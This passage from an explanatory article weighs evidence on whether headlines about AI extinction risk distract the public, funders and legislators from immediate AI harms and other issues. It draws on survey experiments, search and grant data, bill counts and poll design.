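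The participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, in February 2024, Hoes and Gilardi asked 3,000 Americans how likely AI was to cause each problem or be capable of causing it. They realised that this "capability" question might conflate likelihood with impact, so in Study 2, in May, they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons about each separately. Likelihood was the chance of each outcome within ten years, and impact was how significant it would be if it happened. In Study 3, in June, they asked 4,800 Americans all three questions.

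The headlines about extinction did make people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The distraction argument predicts that ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time. This is what happened to them:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines (β) | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
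| Capability | Study 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | Study 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Study 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Study 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Study 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Study 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Study 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually call a value below 0.05 significant. The adjustment is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses. Even if the headlines had no effect, three or four of the 69 tests would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance.

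The only clearly significant change is in Study 1, where people who had read about extinction thought AI *more* capable of causing immediate harms, as we would expect if worry about one danger increases worry about others.

The fall in Study 2 is the best evidence that worry about AI does reduce attention to other dangers. After reading about extinction, people thought problems such as discrimination and misinformation would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points out of 10. This is psychologically plausible, since a biased hiring program may seem less serious compared with extinction. The result missed the usual threshold for statistical significance by only 0.001, which is no reason to ignore it.

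The reason to doubt this is that the same rating rose slightly in Study 3. The published figures imply a margin of error from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as Study 2's looks unlikely. But Study 3 wasn't an exact repeat of Study 2, because it had no British participants and asked each person to rate every statement instead of one of each type. A simple average of the two results is a fall of roughly 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. So a small effect on how serious immediate harms seem is still possible, but a large one is unlikely.

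Hoes and Gilardi also report that people were more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones, and the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Gilardi as saying that people are "much more worried" about the immediate risks. The ratings support only the narrower claim that people thought immediate harms more likely, which is unsurprising when some of them are already happening. People rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about the same, and none of these three questions was about how worried they were.

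The experiments provide little evidence about the effects of months of alarming news, since participants read five headlines once. They also didn't test whether stories about extinction displace other stories in the press, as they might when an editor has room for only one. Participants answered in the first half of 2024, when they could easily separate present harms from a machine escaping human control. After the break-ins of summer 2026, headlines about the two would overlap.

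Hoes and Gilardi list "importance of other societal issues" among the things they measured before Study 3, but they report no result for it in the article. That result would matter most for the wider claim. If people who read about extinction rated those issues as less important, it would be direct evidence that AI alarm crowds out concern beyond AI. Hoes and Gilardi have published their data, so anyone can check. They asked nothing about elites or shelters.

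### Searches, grants and bills

In late 2023, Erich Grunewald compared real-world data on web searches, social media followers, grants and policies from before and after the risk of human extinction from AI became news that spring. Swoboda and colleagues cited his figures against the distraction argument.

Grunewald found that searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" had risen. To separate the effect of extinction talk from general excitement about AI, he built a simple statistical model of Google searches. For most topics, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. More interest in existential risk was associated with somewhat more interest in the linguist Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, and somewhat less interest in copyright.

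Foundations also continued to fund work on AI's present harms. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for such work.

Grunewald rightly called each of these pieces of evidence weak. His model assumes that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which he admits isn't true. Foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so some of the funding he counted may have been decided before the alarm. Searches for Bender could have risen because journalists wanted somebody to argue with the people predicting extinction, which would reflect interest in the quarrel more than in wrongful arrests. He also disclosed that he worked in AI governance and was closer to the safety side. His figures are decent evidence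 against the crudest form of the distraction argument, that attention to present harms suddenly collapsed in 2023. They can't show how much attention those harms would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Legislators began to spend more time on AI. Members of Congress proposed 88 bills about it in 2022 and 181 in 2023, according to *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). State legislators introduced 191 in 2023, more than five times as many as the year before, and passed 14. Many of the new laws dealt with specific, existing uses of AI. Arizona, Minnesota and Texas passed laws on AI in policing, six states limited its use in profiling people, and three acted against deepfakes in political advertising.

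In the year of the extinction statement, American states mostly legislated about the harms that critics say the statement obscures. Governments elsewhere divided their attention less evenly. At the British summit that November, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk.

Bill counts don't show whether other subjects lost attention, because introducing a bill takes little effort, while hearings and votes take up time that a legislature can't easily expand. A state senator who spent 2023 on deepfakes may have had less time for flood defences. In that case, AI in general displaced flood defences, and warnings about extinction would be responsible only if they had prompted her interest in AI. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 explains that interest at least as well.

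Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising AI hype, responded to Hoes and Gilardi's study by saying that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished between distracting individuals, which Hoes and Gilardi had tested, and distracting the groups that lobby for policy, and he thought neither had happened. He also thought that people working on AI safety and people working on AI ethics had often helped each other's causes without wanting to work together.

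*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review published in September 2026, accepts that the experiments count against a simple effect on individuals, but says they do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make its documented harms less visible.

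*From Paperclips to Bombs* tracks discussion on LessWrong, a web forum used by many people in AI safety, the group most likely to be distracted from other dangers. After ChatGPT came out, members turned towards more tangible risks, and most of those who posted wrote about the full range of dangers instead of splitting into camps. Their long-standing worry about superintelligence evidently didn't stop them from noticing nearer problems. But those problems all involved AI, so the finding doesn't show whether members thought less about the climate.

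### Where AI ranks

In 2025, the public broadly favoured strong regulation of AI but ranked AI low compared with other public issues, according to *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). Worry about AI therefore can't have displaced much attention to other public concerns. The break-ins and resignations of 2026 may have since moved AI up the ranking.

Polls of this kind can make worry about AI appear to displace other worries when it hasn't. If AI rises from tenth place to third in a ranking, seven other issues each drop a place, even if everybody is as worried about them as before. Limiting the number of answers can have a similar effect. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people in Britain to name, without prompting, the three things most likely to cause human extinction within a century. This is a useful way to find out which dangers come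 to mind first, but someone who had recently started to worry about AI might leave out asteroids to make room for it, even if she still feared them.

Evensen and colleagues' pandemic survey offers a better design, because it put the same questions about climate change to the same people before and after a new threat arrived. A pollster who had asked people to rate AI, climate change and war separately in early 2026 could return to the same people after that September's warnings and also ask what they think billionaires' shelters are for. If more people than before answered "AI" and fewer answered "climate change", while their own concern about the climate stayed the same, then Jem Bendell's suspicion about the bunkers would be right even though worry about AI had not displaced worry about the climate.
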